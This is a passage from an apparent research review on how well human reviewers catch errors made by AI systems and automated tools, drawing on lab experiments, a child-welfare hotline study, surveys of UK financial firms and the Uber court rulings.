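Under some conditions, people respond to rarity in the opposite way. Levari and colleagues reported in 2018 that when people sorted items from a continuous range, one at a time and without feedback, they began to include borderline items they had previously left out of a category as its members became rare. Psychologists call this *prevalence-induced concept change*. In an office, it would mean that a reviewer who sees fewer bad closures over time starts objecting to closures that would have passed a year earlier.

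Caruso and colleagues explain how feedback could produce the two opposite results. Without feedback, a long run of "no" answers may make people doubt their idea of what they are looking for, so they relax it. Feedback removes this doubt by confirming that "no" was right, and they become stricter. In 2021, Lyu and colleagues found that people widened the category without feedback and narrowed it with feedback.

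This widening of categories is weaker in tasks closer to real work. Without feedback, people who watched for road hazards showed no low-prevalence effect, but they did not reliably widen their idea of a hazard. Experts and novices who looked for cancerous blood cells behaved similarly. In an experiment with images of skin lesions, people without feedback widened the category only slightly.

These results are hard to reconcile with those from the hospital, where radiologists get only partial feedback and still missed more than twice as many cancers. Perhaps professionals already know, without feedback, how rare cancer is. Papesh and colleagues offered a similar explanation for an experiment in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same stranger. The low-prevalence effect appeared only when people got feedback, which Papesh and colleagues thought had shown them how rare the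 mismatches were.

Bank reviewers are probably more like the radiologists. They know most closures are correct, and they seldom find out which ones they should have challenged. Companies would still benefit from knowing which way their reviewers are drifting, because the two effects distort the override rate in opposite directions. If the system's error rate halves while reviewers become stricter about evidence, the override rate falls by more than half and the system looks better than it is. If reviewers instead start to count more things as errors, the override rate may not fall at all, and managers may conclude that the system has not improved.

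### From images to loan files

Airport screeners often spend only about six seconds on an image (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019, *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*). A loan file or the written account of an alert takes minutes to read. Early quitting could therefore be a bigger problem in offices, because a reviewer saves more time by giving up on a file. But a reviewer can also work through a list of documents to open, which someone looking for a tool in a jumble of photographs can't do. I expect a good checklist to matter more for the long files, though none of these experiments tested one.

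Laboratory tasks also have clear right answers, because the experimenter decides where to put the targets. The right answers are often less clear in office work and medicine. Wolfe notes that it is surprisingly hard to get a group of radiologists to agree that a "normal" chest X-ray contains nothing suspicious. Two analysts may also disagree about whether a customer's cash deposits are suspicious, and without an agreed answer, a detection rate can't be calculated.

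Face matching is probably the closest to a bank's routine work of the tasks that Caruso and colleagues discuss, since banks compare customers with the photographs on their identity documents. Network security has a near equivalent to alert review. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* describes analysts who investigate software alerts one by one, most of them false, and calls the work tedious and monotonous. An experiment that varied the share of real attacks among such alerts would directly test whether the low-prevalence effect extends to written records.

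Most of these participants also began without an answer, as someone does when looking for a tool in a picture. But an analyst who opens a file that an AI agent has closed can see the agent's conclusion, and often its reasons, before looking at any of the evidence.

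## Experiments in which people review machine decisions

In experiments, people miss many of a machine's mistakes, and how many they miss depends heavily on the kind of mistake. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked people to check figures that supposedly came from an AI. Participants caught 82% of figures with mistyped digits but only 31% of figures that broke a reporting rule. Such experiments rely on *seeded errors*, known mistakes that researchers place among the machine's answers to see whether reviewers flag them.

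A reviewer can approve a wrong decision for three reasons. They may not have checked it, like an analyst who confirms a closed alert without opening the account history. They may have checked it but missed the error, like an analyst who reads the history but overlooks a transfer. Or they may have seen the error but deferred to the system, because it is usually right or because objecting means extra work. The remedy depends on the reason. More time may help an analyst who skims, but it does little for one who already suspects a mistake and approves the closure anyway.

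Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, similarly distinguish between doubting an AI's answer, checking it and relying on it. Nearly all the experiments they reviewed measured reliance, but few measured doubt or checking directly. Most of the experiments therefore show that people accepted errors, but not why.

### An AI that reviewers knew was biased

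Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran an experiment at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each professional chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of a loan to pay back in a game. The professionals could earn more by choosing applicants who had done well.

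About a third of the professionals chose between the two applicants unaided, and the rest saw an AI's grades for both. Some had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. Others had a "generic" AI that used both, strongly favouring men and somewhat favouring Germans. The researchers told the professionals that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate, so they did not have to discover its bias themselves.

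The professionals followed the fair AI and the generic AI equally readily. Those without an AI tended to favour women. Those with the fair AI showed no such preference, and those with the generic AI favoured men, so knowing about the bias evidently did not stop it from influencing them.

But even when an AI graded one applicant well above the other, the professionals chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals were averse to algorithms rather than too trusting. Most of them would have earned significantly more by following either AI every time.

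Whether the professionals who followed the generic AI made a mistake is also debatable. Their pay depended on picking strong performers, and in the researchers' tests the generic models predicted performance more accurately than the fair ones (about 91% to 92% against 85%). In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI. Reviewers who notice a bias may well leave it uncorrected if they have no instructions about it.

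This experiment has no detection rate because the bias showed only across many choices, and no single choice was clearly wrong. An analyst who reads one loan file at a time would have the same difficulty spotting a biased system.

### The same wrong grade from a colleague or an AI

The mistake was much more obvious in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026). The researchers showed each of 1,339 Greek teachers one student exercise, a list marking its five answers as right or wrong, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw an exercise with four right answers and a fair grade of 8, so the 5 was too harsh. Others saw one with only one right answer and a fair grade of 2, so the 5 was too lenient. About half the teachers read that a colleague had proposed the grade, and the rest read that an AI system had. The teachers then gave their own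 grade.

Among teachers who saw the harsh grade, the final grade was on average 1.39 points from the fair one when the proposal was labelled as a colleague's, and 1.59 points when it was labelled as an AI's. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated that the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points, or 22%. The raw difference was smaller, at 0.20 points, or about 14%.

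The label made no detectable difference to lenient grades. The confidence interval (−0.63 to 0.41 points) includes an effect as large as the one for harsh grades, but a pooled analysis did find that the two cases differed.

The label's effect is also small compared with that of the proposed grade. A teacher who left the harsh 5 unchanged would be 3 points off, so an average gap of 1.39 means that nearly half of the error remained even when the proposed grade came from a colleague. Some of those teachers may have had their own reasons, such as marking for effort, but many probably just stayed close to the proposed grade. A company that replaced its AI with a junior analyst would still have some of this problem.

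Goulas and colleagues interpret the extra gap under the AI label as deference because the list revealed the answer. But some of the gap could also come from teachers who trusted the AI and skipped the list, since the grades alone cannot show whether they read it. The researchers' explanation for the deference is less convincing, because they attribute most of the effect to teachers seeing the AI as more able, yet also report that teachers rated human graders as more able than algorithms in both cases.

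The label had a clear effect on younger, more educated and more technologically confident teachers, but no clear effect on their counterparts. The confidence intervals for some of these groups overlap, so this evidence is too weak to justify keeping technologically confident people away from review work.

### Errors that the file does not reveal

Reviewers cannot see some errors, however carefully they look. In an experiment reported in *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024), 292 people, mostly students at the Swiss university ETH Zurich, predicted where American high-school students had ranked in a national maths test. They worked from 20 profiles, each with nine facts such as the student's favourite subject. For each set of five profiles, they chose estimates from either a statistical model or another person, knowing that both were equally accurate on average. One group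 had to accept the estimates unchanged, while the other could adjust them.

Letting people adjust the model's estimates made them more likely to choose it, 73% of the time compared with 66% when they had to accept its estimates. It also made the final predictions slightly worse. They were off by 18.0 percentiles on average, compared with 17.4 in the group that could not make adjustments, a difference that was only just statistically significant.

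Participants who could adjust the estimates changed 63% of them. But they changed the worst estimates, those at least 26 percentiles off, slightly less often than the rest (60% against 64%) and by smaller amounts. Sele and Chugunova conclude that the human monitors failed to serve as an "emergency brake".

It seems a little harsh to fault the participants for missing the bad estimates. An estimate can be a sensible reading of a student's profile and still be far off, because some students do much better or worse than their profiles suggest. The participants had only the facts that the model had used and never learned the true scores, so they had no good way to tell which estimates were bad. An analyst who can check only an agent's own summary is in a similar position.

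When the evidence shows an error, reviewers catch large errors more easily than small ones. *EduPanel* (2026) reports a test in which experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 29% of seeded two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. Overall, they caught 44% of errors and wrongly flagged 10% of correct ratings, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. At those rates, reviewers of 10,000 decisions with a 1% error rate would catch 44 errors and raise 990 false alarms.

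The paper also suggests that experts often recognised a bad rating without changing their own. Experts whose own ratings were already right had no reason to change them, so leaving a rating unchanged does not necessarily show deference.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who reviewed a log of an AI agent's steps missed small errors that had a large effect on the result.

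Reviewers may also lack the knowledge to recognise an error. *Toward Human AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* compares people and an AI on 1,886 questions. The AI answered 68.9% correctly. People were right and the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of all the questions, so people working alone would have correctly answered about 29% of the questions the AI got wrong. Reviewers could catch more than this, since checking an answer is often easier than producing one, but the result suggests that many misses in such experiments come from a lack of knowledge rather than from laziness or trust in the AI.

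Letting people look for more evidence does not always help them catch errors. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave participants answers from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, and told them the model was usually, but not always, right. Participants were more confident in the answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. Perhaps they searched mainly for support, which would make errors harder to see.

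### How 36 programmers missed defects

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, followed reviewers step by step, so their experiment comes closest to separating the three failures. They asked 36 people with at least basic Python programming skills to complete six short tasks with an AI coding agent. In two tasks, the agent wrote correct code. In two others, its code had a defect that made an automatic check fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, the code had a "silent" defect and passed the check. The programmers could read, test and edit the code, and they knew that code could pass the check without meeting every requirement.

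The programmers fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was nearly as high when they missed a defect as when they fixed one, so reviewers' stated confidence would be a poor guide to which approvals to check again.

One task was to add up a member's approved charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the example supplied with the task or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily expose the error. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero and the code would give a different total.

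The researchers traced what each programmer did before handing in the code. The 43 misses break down as follows.

| How far the programmer got | Misses |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic check alone | 6 |
| Checked only in a general way, for example by rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognising it | 5 |
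| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

Programmers clearly failed to look in only six of these cases. In four others, they saw the defect and may have deferred to the agent, but they may instead have been unable to repair the code. In the remaining 33, they did some checking but missed the problem, usually because they had not thought about what could go wrong. Some asked the agent to check its own work. Most of these people would look like diligent reviewers in a company's records. A log of opened files can therefore identify an analyst who never looks, but not one who looks at the wrong things.

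The programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. They presumably spent some of the extra time fixing the defect, so the difference does not show that hurried programmers would have caught more defects by slowing down.

Skill and the type of defect had clearer effects. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often used AI agents did no better than people who seldom did. Detection ranged from 75% for code that ignored refunds to 8% for code that wrongly merged two classes when one began just as the other ended.

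After the programmers learned how they had done on the first three tasks, they fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. Nearly all of them had already been making extra checks, so the improvement came mostly from directing those checks at the right places and interpreting the results correctly. There was no comparison group that went without feedback, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from practice.

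Visible failures may also have made the programmers more careful, but only briefly. When a silent defect came right after a visible failure, they fixed 12 of 24 defects. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. A single success may have been enough to restore their trust, but Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding only suggestive. The 11 tasks came from just six people, and the result was only just statistically significant. Overall, programmers caught about 40% of silent defects whether the visible failure came earlier or later in the round.

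If it holds up, the lower figure is more relevant to routine work. Four of the six tasks in this experiment began with faulty code, whereas in a queue with a 1% error rate, almost every error comes after a long run of correct decisions.

### Changing how often the AI is wrong

Beck and colleagues tested whether reviewers become careless when an AI's first answers are correct, using a task that resembles office work. They recruited 2,784 people online to check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. Each participant saw ten tables, each with a figure that supposedly came from an AI, and marked each figure as correct or incorrect. The first three figures were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the others. Everyone then saw the same seven figures, four of which were wrong.

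Whether the first three figures were correct had no meaningful effect on how many later errors people caught. This counts against the idea that reviewers form a lasting opinion of a system within a few cases. It is weaker evidence about complacency, which appeared after about 20 minutes in the flight-simulator experiments. Participants here spent about a minute on each table, and even those who started with three correct figures saw errors in 40% of their cases.

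Whether participants caught an error depended most on the knowledge needed to spot it. They caught 82% of mistyped digits and about 77% of figures copied from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. One correct figure looked wrong to anyone without specialist knowledge, and only 21% of participants judged it correctly. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants did not improve accuracy, which fits the view that many people had looked but could not see the problem. However, the bonus was only £0.75, and most participants had little chance of winning it.

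Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it and were more accurate overall. They also rejected more correct figures, which suggests that at least part of their advantage came from a lower threshold for rejecting figures. A low threshold works better in a test where four of seven figures are wrong than in a queue where 1% are, so this result is weak evidence for staffing a bank's review team with sceptics.

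Half of the participants had to enter the right value whenever they called a figure wrong. They objected less often than the other participants, both to wrong figures and to correct ones, as one would expect if the extra work made people less willing to object. Some of them may have seen an error and let it pass to save effort rather than because they deferred to the machine.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) directly tested how error rates affect people's willingness to use an AI, but not their ability to catch its errors. In the experiment, 577 American adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail at one, three or five. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

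The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. If participants had expected the tool to keep failing at the same rate, the chance to use it would have been worth 45 cents after one failure and 25 cents after five. That value fell by 44%, but the average bid fell by only 22%. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so doubts about their skill may have kept all the bids low. Still, the result suggests that people notice a change in the error rate but adjust to it less than they should.

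None of these experiments had people review hundreds of AI decisions with an error rate near 1%. The argument that the low-prevalence effect affects reviewers of such decisions is so far based on experiments with images and the hospital experiment with mammograms.

### Trusting bad advice and distrusting a good system

An experiment with radiologists provides some of the strongest evidence that experts follow bad advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the experiment, in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

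Experience helped a good deal, but the experts still got more than half of these mammograms wrong. Everyone saw the ten good suggestions first, so the experiment cannot show whether those suggestions caused the trust. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) likewise found that wrong advice from a supposed AI affected how people judged defendants in simulated criminal cases.

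Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, seem to have found the reverse. The radiologists in their experiment gave the AI's predictions too little weight and, on average, did not perform better with them. They also treated the AI's prediction and their own reading as independent evidence. If a radiologist and an AI both react to the same shadow on a scan, their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, most cases should go to either the AI or a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist with AI help.

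The two results are compatible because radiologists who cannot tell good suggestions from bad ones may ignore many that would have helped and still follow some that mislead them. To reduce both problems, radiologists would need to get better at telling good suggestions from bad ones, not just trust the suggestions more or less overall.

Distrust matters most when the machine is better than its reviewer. Recchia and colleagues cite Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis of 106 experiments, in which people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two would have done alone. The combination usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate, but better than either alone when the people were more accurate. Companies tend to automate decisions that a machine handles well, so their AI is more likely to be more accurate than its reviewers. A reviewer who lowers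 average accuracy may still be worth having if the few errors they catch are very serious.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes a tool for checking requests for default judgments, which are court rulings against people who have not answered a claim. The reviewer must confirm that the documents meet a list of legal requirements, and the tool assesses each requirement and cites the relevant passages. Reviewers with the tool were faster and 5.3 percentage points more accurate than those without it.

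This is close to what a bank analyst does with a loan file, and the citations may have helped by showing people where to look. But the result measures how well people checked the documents with the tool's help, not how many of the tool's mistakes they caught. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* warns that an average improvement can hide rare but severe failures. A reviewer who is right more often with an AI may still approve most of the AI's mistakes.

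## Measurements and surveys from working organisations

A bank whose staff check an AI system can count the errors they catch, but it rarely finds out how many they miss. If a reviewer wrongly approves closing a money-laundering alert, the case is archived with thousands of correct ones, and the launderer has no reason to report the mistake. Workplace detection rates are therefore scarce, and the main field evidence in favour of human review comes from a child-welfare hotline. Surveys of companies are easier to find, but they cover which checks firms have, not how many errors those checks catch.

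### How to count missed errors

The most obvious method is a blind second review, in which another person re-examines approved decisions without seeing the first reviewer's verdict. This takes a lot of time when errors are rare. In the earlier example of 10,000 decisions, a 1% error rate and a reviewer who catches half of the errors, about 50 errors remain among 9,950 approved decisions. A second reviewer who reads 5,000 of those decisions at three minutes each will spend 250 hours and come across about 25 errors, some of which they will also overlook.

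If two people independently read the same files, a company can estimate how many errors both of them missed. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by tagging some and seeing how many tagged fish turn up in the next catch. Suppose Anna finds 50 errors, Ben finds 40, and 20 are on both lists. Ben found 20 of Anna's 50, which suggests that he catches 40% of all errors. If his 40 errors are 40% of the total, there were 100 errors, and since Anna and Ben found 70 between them, they missed 30.

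The estimate assumes that the errors Anna catches are no easier for Ben than the ones she misses. Real errors vary a lot in difficulty, so the method will usually overestimate the share that reviewers catch. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people caught 82% of mistyped digits but only 31% of errors that broke a reporting rule. If a company's errors were half of each kind, reviewers with those rates would catch 56.5% of them. But two such reviewers would mostly find the same mistyped digits, so the method would estimate their detection rate at 68%.

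Companies can also judge decisions by their later outcomes. A lender eventually sees which borrowers default, although some sound loans go bad and some reckless ones are repaid. It never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, so wrongful refusals go undetected.

Covert tests avoid this problem because the tester knows the right answer in advance. The hospital experiment that added mammograms with known results to radiologists' normal work was such a test, although the radiologists had agreed to it. The detection rate from a covert test applies only to the kinds of error the tester planted.

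Malfunctions sometimes produce test errors that nobody deliberately planted. If a system produces wrong results for a while and someone can later calculate the right ones, every affected decision can serve as a test. However, the company must first notice the malfunction and then be willing to let outsiders study it.

### Undercover tests of airport security

The best-known result from covert tests comes from airport security. Peltier and Becker write that baggage screeners miss as many as 95% of targets. They cite a 2015 ABC News report that undercover investigators from the US Department of Homeland Security got mock weapons and explosives past security in 67 of 70 attempts. Even with only 70 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would run from about 88% to 99% if the attempts were a random sample.

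However, the tests covered the whole checkpoint, not only the reading of X-ray images. In one, a screener missed a fake explosive taped to the investigator's back during a pat-down. The news report also gave no false alarm rate, so nobody can calculate the screeners' d′ from it. The investigators were trying to get past the screeners, while an AI agent that misreads a date does nothing to hide the mistake. I would not use the 95% to predict how many ordinary errors a bank's reviewers miss.

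The tests are better evidence that a check can fail badly without anyone noticing from day to day. Passengers who carry a weapon through security don't report it. (Airports also insert fake threat images into screeners' normal X-ray work, which tests image reading more directly.)

### A faulty risk score at a child-welfare hotline

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a malfunction in a risk-scoring tool used by a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Hotline workers took calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decided whether to investigate. The county introduced the tool in August 2016 to score risk from 1 to 20 using public records. One model predicted whether the authorities would later remove the child from home, and another predicted whether someone would report the child again. The worker saw the highest score for any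 child in the case. If the removal score was 18 or more, the tool labelled the investigation mandatory, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

A fault made some database queries return zeros instead of a family's real records, so the tool sometimes showed the wrong score. Most scores were still right or nearly right. The county disclosed the fault, and the researchers worked out the scores the tool should have shown. They analysed 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, leaving out those the law required the county to investigate.

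The workers paid attention to the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after they started using it, but they chose different ones. The share investigated rose from 58% to 71% among families that a working tool would have labelled mandatory.

They were also less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, as these figures show.

| Reports | Share investigated |
|---|---|
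| Shown a score of 11 to 15 that was too low | Nearly 60% |
| Shown a score of 11 to 15 that was correct or too high | About 30% |
| All those labelled mandatory | 66% |
| Those labelled mandatory by mistake | 57% |

The results in the first two rows are encouraging. Workers who saw the same mid-range scores investigated about twice as many of the families whose risk the tool had underestimated. If an investigation counts as an objection to the score, this corresponds to a d′ of about 0.8.

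The last two rows show weaker results. Workers declined 43% of the mistaken labels and 34% of all labels, which puts d′ somewhat above 0.24, because the 34% includes the mistaken labels. More than half of the mistaken labels still led to an investigation. The workers may have been right in those cases, since a family with a correct score of 17 may well need a visit. Needing a supervisor's approval may also have discouraged workers from objecting.

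Outcomes after the investigations suggest that the workers' objections were often sound. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, more than half of those whose score understated their risk went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others. Families that were not investigated have no comparable outcome, so the number who needed help and did not get it is unknown.

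### Information the tool lacked

The workers could draw on two sources of information that the faulty calculation left out, the caller's description of the situation and the family's records in the county's database, where the correct entries were still in place. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so they knew how to read the records without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think all of this probably helped, along with having enough time to look.

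The errors may have been easier to spot because the fault replaced real entries with zeros. It could therefore affect only families with something on record, and a worker who opened the database would find that record. This could explain why, among families that a working tool would have labelled mandatory, workers investigated roughly the same share whatever score they saw, even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low.

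People in Sele and Chugunova's maths-test experiment had no such extra information and failed to single out the model's worst estimates. A bank analyst who can open the account history is better placed, more like the hotline workers.

Bank staff can also know things that never enter the system. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), an interview study of German lending by the Berlin research institute HIIG, includes an adviser's account of a couple on parental leave. The adviser would not have expected the bank to offer them a mortgage, but a caseworker understood the situation and told the adviser to process the application by hand. Such knowledge helps only if the case reaches someone who can act on it. The banks' traffic-light system automatically approves green applications and rejects red ones, and only the unclear yellow ones go to a risk analyst. Front-desk staff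 may know that a red light is a mistake but normally have no authority to change it.

### How far the hotline result applies to companies

The workers may have compensated for the wrong scores without realising the scores were wrong. A worker who hears an alarming call and decides to investigate will correct an underestimate even if they barely glance at the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have discovered the fault if the tool had displayed the inputs behind its scores, which implies that they did not discover it. The worker's reason for investigating makes no difference to a child in danger, but a company needs its reviewers to report faults as well as work around them, because an unreported fault will keep producing errors.

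The hotline workers also had an easier job than many reviewers of AI decisions. The tool gave them a number and they still had to decide every call themselves, whereas an analyst who confirms closures starts from a finished decision. The workers also investigated almost half of all reports, so they were not looking for one case in a hundred.

They also corrected one kind of mistake better than the other. They showed no clear tendency to discount scores that were too high, except in the highest bracket. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on judges in Maryland, who sometimes received sentencing recommendations containing human errors. The judges tended to discount mistakenly harsh recommendations, but were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offenders. A company that measures only how often reviewers catch wrongful refusals may therefore learn little about how often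 they catch wrongful approvals.

It is also unclear whether the result would last. The researchers ask whether people hired after the tool arrived would do as well. Bainbridge had the same worry about operators who have never run the plant by hand. In a 2025 survey by the recruitment firm Russell Reynolds, cited in a Mondaq article, about 60% of financial services leaders worried that relying too much on AI could hold back their employees' critical thinking.

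Despite these limits, the study is valuable because it observed trained people making real decisions with serious consequences. It is good evidence that reviewers can make up for some of a system's errors when they have independent information and are free to use it.

### Review times and approval rates

A detection rate from a child-welfare hotline can't be applied to fraud alerts, sanctions matches, insurance claims or moderated posts, because the errors and the available evidence differ, so each kind of work needs its own measurement. Outsiders don't even know how often Starling's and FIS's agents are wrong about money-laundering alerts.

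Companies have plenty of data on how long reviews take and how often reviewers approve. They can use review times to show that a check is *not* working. Suppose opening the source documents takes at least 20 seconds, and reviewers approve 30% of cases in less time than that. In those cases, they can't have caught errors visible only in the documents. If such errors are spread evenly across cases, reviewers detect at most 70% of them.

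Long review times are less informative than short ones. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers spent an average of 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed the defect, and most of them had done some checking.

Approval rates over time are even harder to interpret because, like override rates, they depend on both the quality of the agent and the quality of the checking. The Allegheny figures are more informative because the researchers could compare how workers responded to right and wrong scores. A company that finds a fault in its own system can make the same comparison by counting how many of the affected decisions its reviewers approved. This takes little extra work because the reviews have already happened.

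A person approving an AI agent's work may have to review a long record of steps instead of a single decision. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but usually no agent acted on it. A person who read the whole record could have found that evidence, but the records of the other 28% contained none.

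The typical error arose 18% of the way through a run, long before its effects became visible, so someone who checks only the last few steps may miss it. These figures suggest what a careful reader could have found, but they don't measure what people find in practice. An AI model did the analysis, and most of the runs were attempts at public test questions rather than company work.

### What financial firms say about their checks

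The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 196 firms for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Of the 105 that answered the full questionnaire, 80% had deployed AI agents, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Most of the agents help people make decisions. Some 46% of firms had agents that act within fixed rules, 22% had agents that need a person's approval for certain actions, and only 2%, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy. At most 9% used or planned to use agents for tasks such as initiating payments or approving customer outcomes.

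These firms therefore still rely heavily on people, but many do not keep checking how well the arrangement works. DIGIT reports that 94% had company-wide AI policies, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring, and about half reported periodic reviews. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that human approval and reviews before launch were much more common than checks afterwards. A review before launch can't catch an error that appears when a supplier updates its model six months later. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that the FCA found some firms did not adapt their monitoring as their systems changed.

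Financial firms doubt that case-by-case approval can keep up. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that participants at meetings in late 2025 said AI agents challenge the idea of a human in the loop. Several wanted risk management to put more emphasis on testing systems and monitoring their results. That would be a reasonable response to the evidence on human reviewers, but it would require ongoing monitoring, which about half of the firms in the survey did not report.

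The percentages count firms rather than decisions. Lewis Silkin notes that the ten respondents with the most AI accounted for 43% of all reported systems and 62% of those that firms considered most important. If those ten monitor their systems well, most of the important systems could have good monitoring even though half of the firms have none. The reverse is also possible. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the results describe only the firms that took part.

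Checks are especially hard to assess when a firm buys its AI from someone else. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms considered most important, and for these systems 81% of firms relied on the supplier's assurances and contract terms. The suppliers may not know how well their products work either. *AlphaEval* (2026) surveyed 27 companies that make AI products and found that 17 had little confidence in their own evaluation methods and only five had dedicated testing staff. All 27 companies had ties to one start-up accelerator, so a bank's larger suppliers may do better.

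The 2025 survey of 56 institutions by the Institute of International Finance (IIF), an industry association, and the consultancy EY gives a more favourable picture. The IIF (2025) says the survey highlights "strong governance and oversight techniques". According to Mondaq, the safeguards include alerts, performance monitoring, backup systems and kill switches.

A list like this shows that firms have safeguards, but not that the safeguards work. A firm whose reviewers catch 90% of errors and one whose reviewers catch 10% can both truthfully answer that a person checks every decision, and neither may know its own catch rate. The people who fill in these surveys also have a reason to describe their controls favourably, particularly when a regulator is asking.

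### Human evaluation of deployed AI agents

Teams outside finance also rely on human judgment. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who build AI agents and analysed 86 systems in use or in pilot trials. Of these systems, 74% relied mainly on human evaluation, and 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. The researchers also interviewed 20 teams, who often described people as the final check on an agent's output.

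The 74% figure describes how teams judge whether an agent works, which is broader than approving individual decisions. Missed errors still matter more when teams judge agents this way. Three quarters of the teams used expert feedback or comparisons between versions instead of formal benchmarks (fixed sets of test cases with known answers). If the experts overlook a certain kind of error, the team may have no other measurement that would reveal it.

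These teams could often let people check more slowly. Two thirds of the systems could take minutes or longer to respond, and 15 of the 20 teams interviewed had agents that could run in the background. If reviewers of such systems rush, it is more likely because their time is expensive than because the task is urgent.

Pan and colleagues recruited many respondents through their own professional networks and events, and they warn against treating their percentages as estimates for all AI agents. They collected the data between April and November 2025, so practice may have changed since. Researchers could learn more from a future survey by asking each company when it last measured its reviewers' detection rate, how it measured it and what the result was.

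## Court cases, fines and supervisory rules

Courts and regulators can demand records that a company would not volunteer in a survey, so their findings show in detail how a particular check failed. The findings can't show how often checks fail, because people don't sue over errors that a reviewer caught or that no one has noticed.

In two well-known cases, employees signed off on software's selections. Uber's software flagged drivers for fraud, and software at the American health insurer Cigna picked out medical bills to reject. Two other cases began with human error, when Citigroup employees entered a wrong amount. These errors got past pop-up warnings, a monitoring desk and a second employee's approval. Companies now use the same kinds of safeguard to catch AI mistakes.

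### Uber's fraud reviewers

Uber's software applied dozens of rules to flag drivers who might be committing fraud. Two members of its risk team then investigated, and both had to agree before Uber closed an account. Under Uber's internal protocols, they were supposed to consider facts beyond the software's output. On paper, this is a stricter check than having one analyst confirm that an alert can be closed. In 2021 a district court in Amsterdam accepted Uber's process as meaningful human involvement, according to the law firm De Clercq.

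In a case brought by four drivers who had lost their accounts, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on 4 April 2023 that Uber had made three of the four decisions by automated means alone. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains that Uber had not shown how its staff influenced those three decisions, and that the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers or heard their side. The fourth driver lost because Uber had held a personal interview before closing the account. The barristers' chambers Fountain Court, one of whose members advised the drivers' lawyer, reports that the court considered the staff reviews little more than "a purely symbolic act".

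One court therefore accepted the written procedure, but the next did not. Uber's reviewers may have read every file carefully, but the company couldn't show that they had. A log of what each reviewer opened, what they concluded and how often they cleared a driver would have been better evidence. The ruling was on how Uber made its decisions, not whether the three drivers had cheated, so we can't tell from it whether the reviewers missed any errors.

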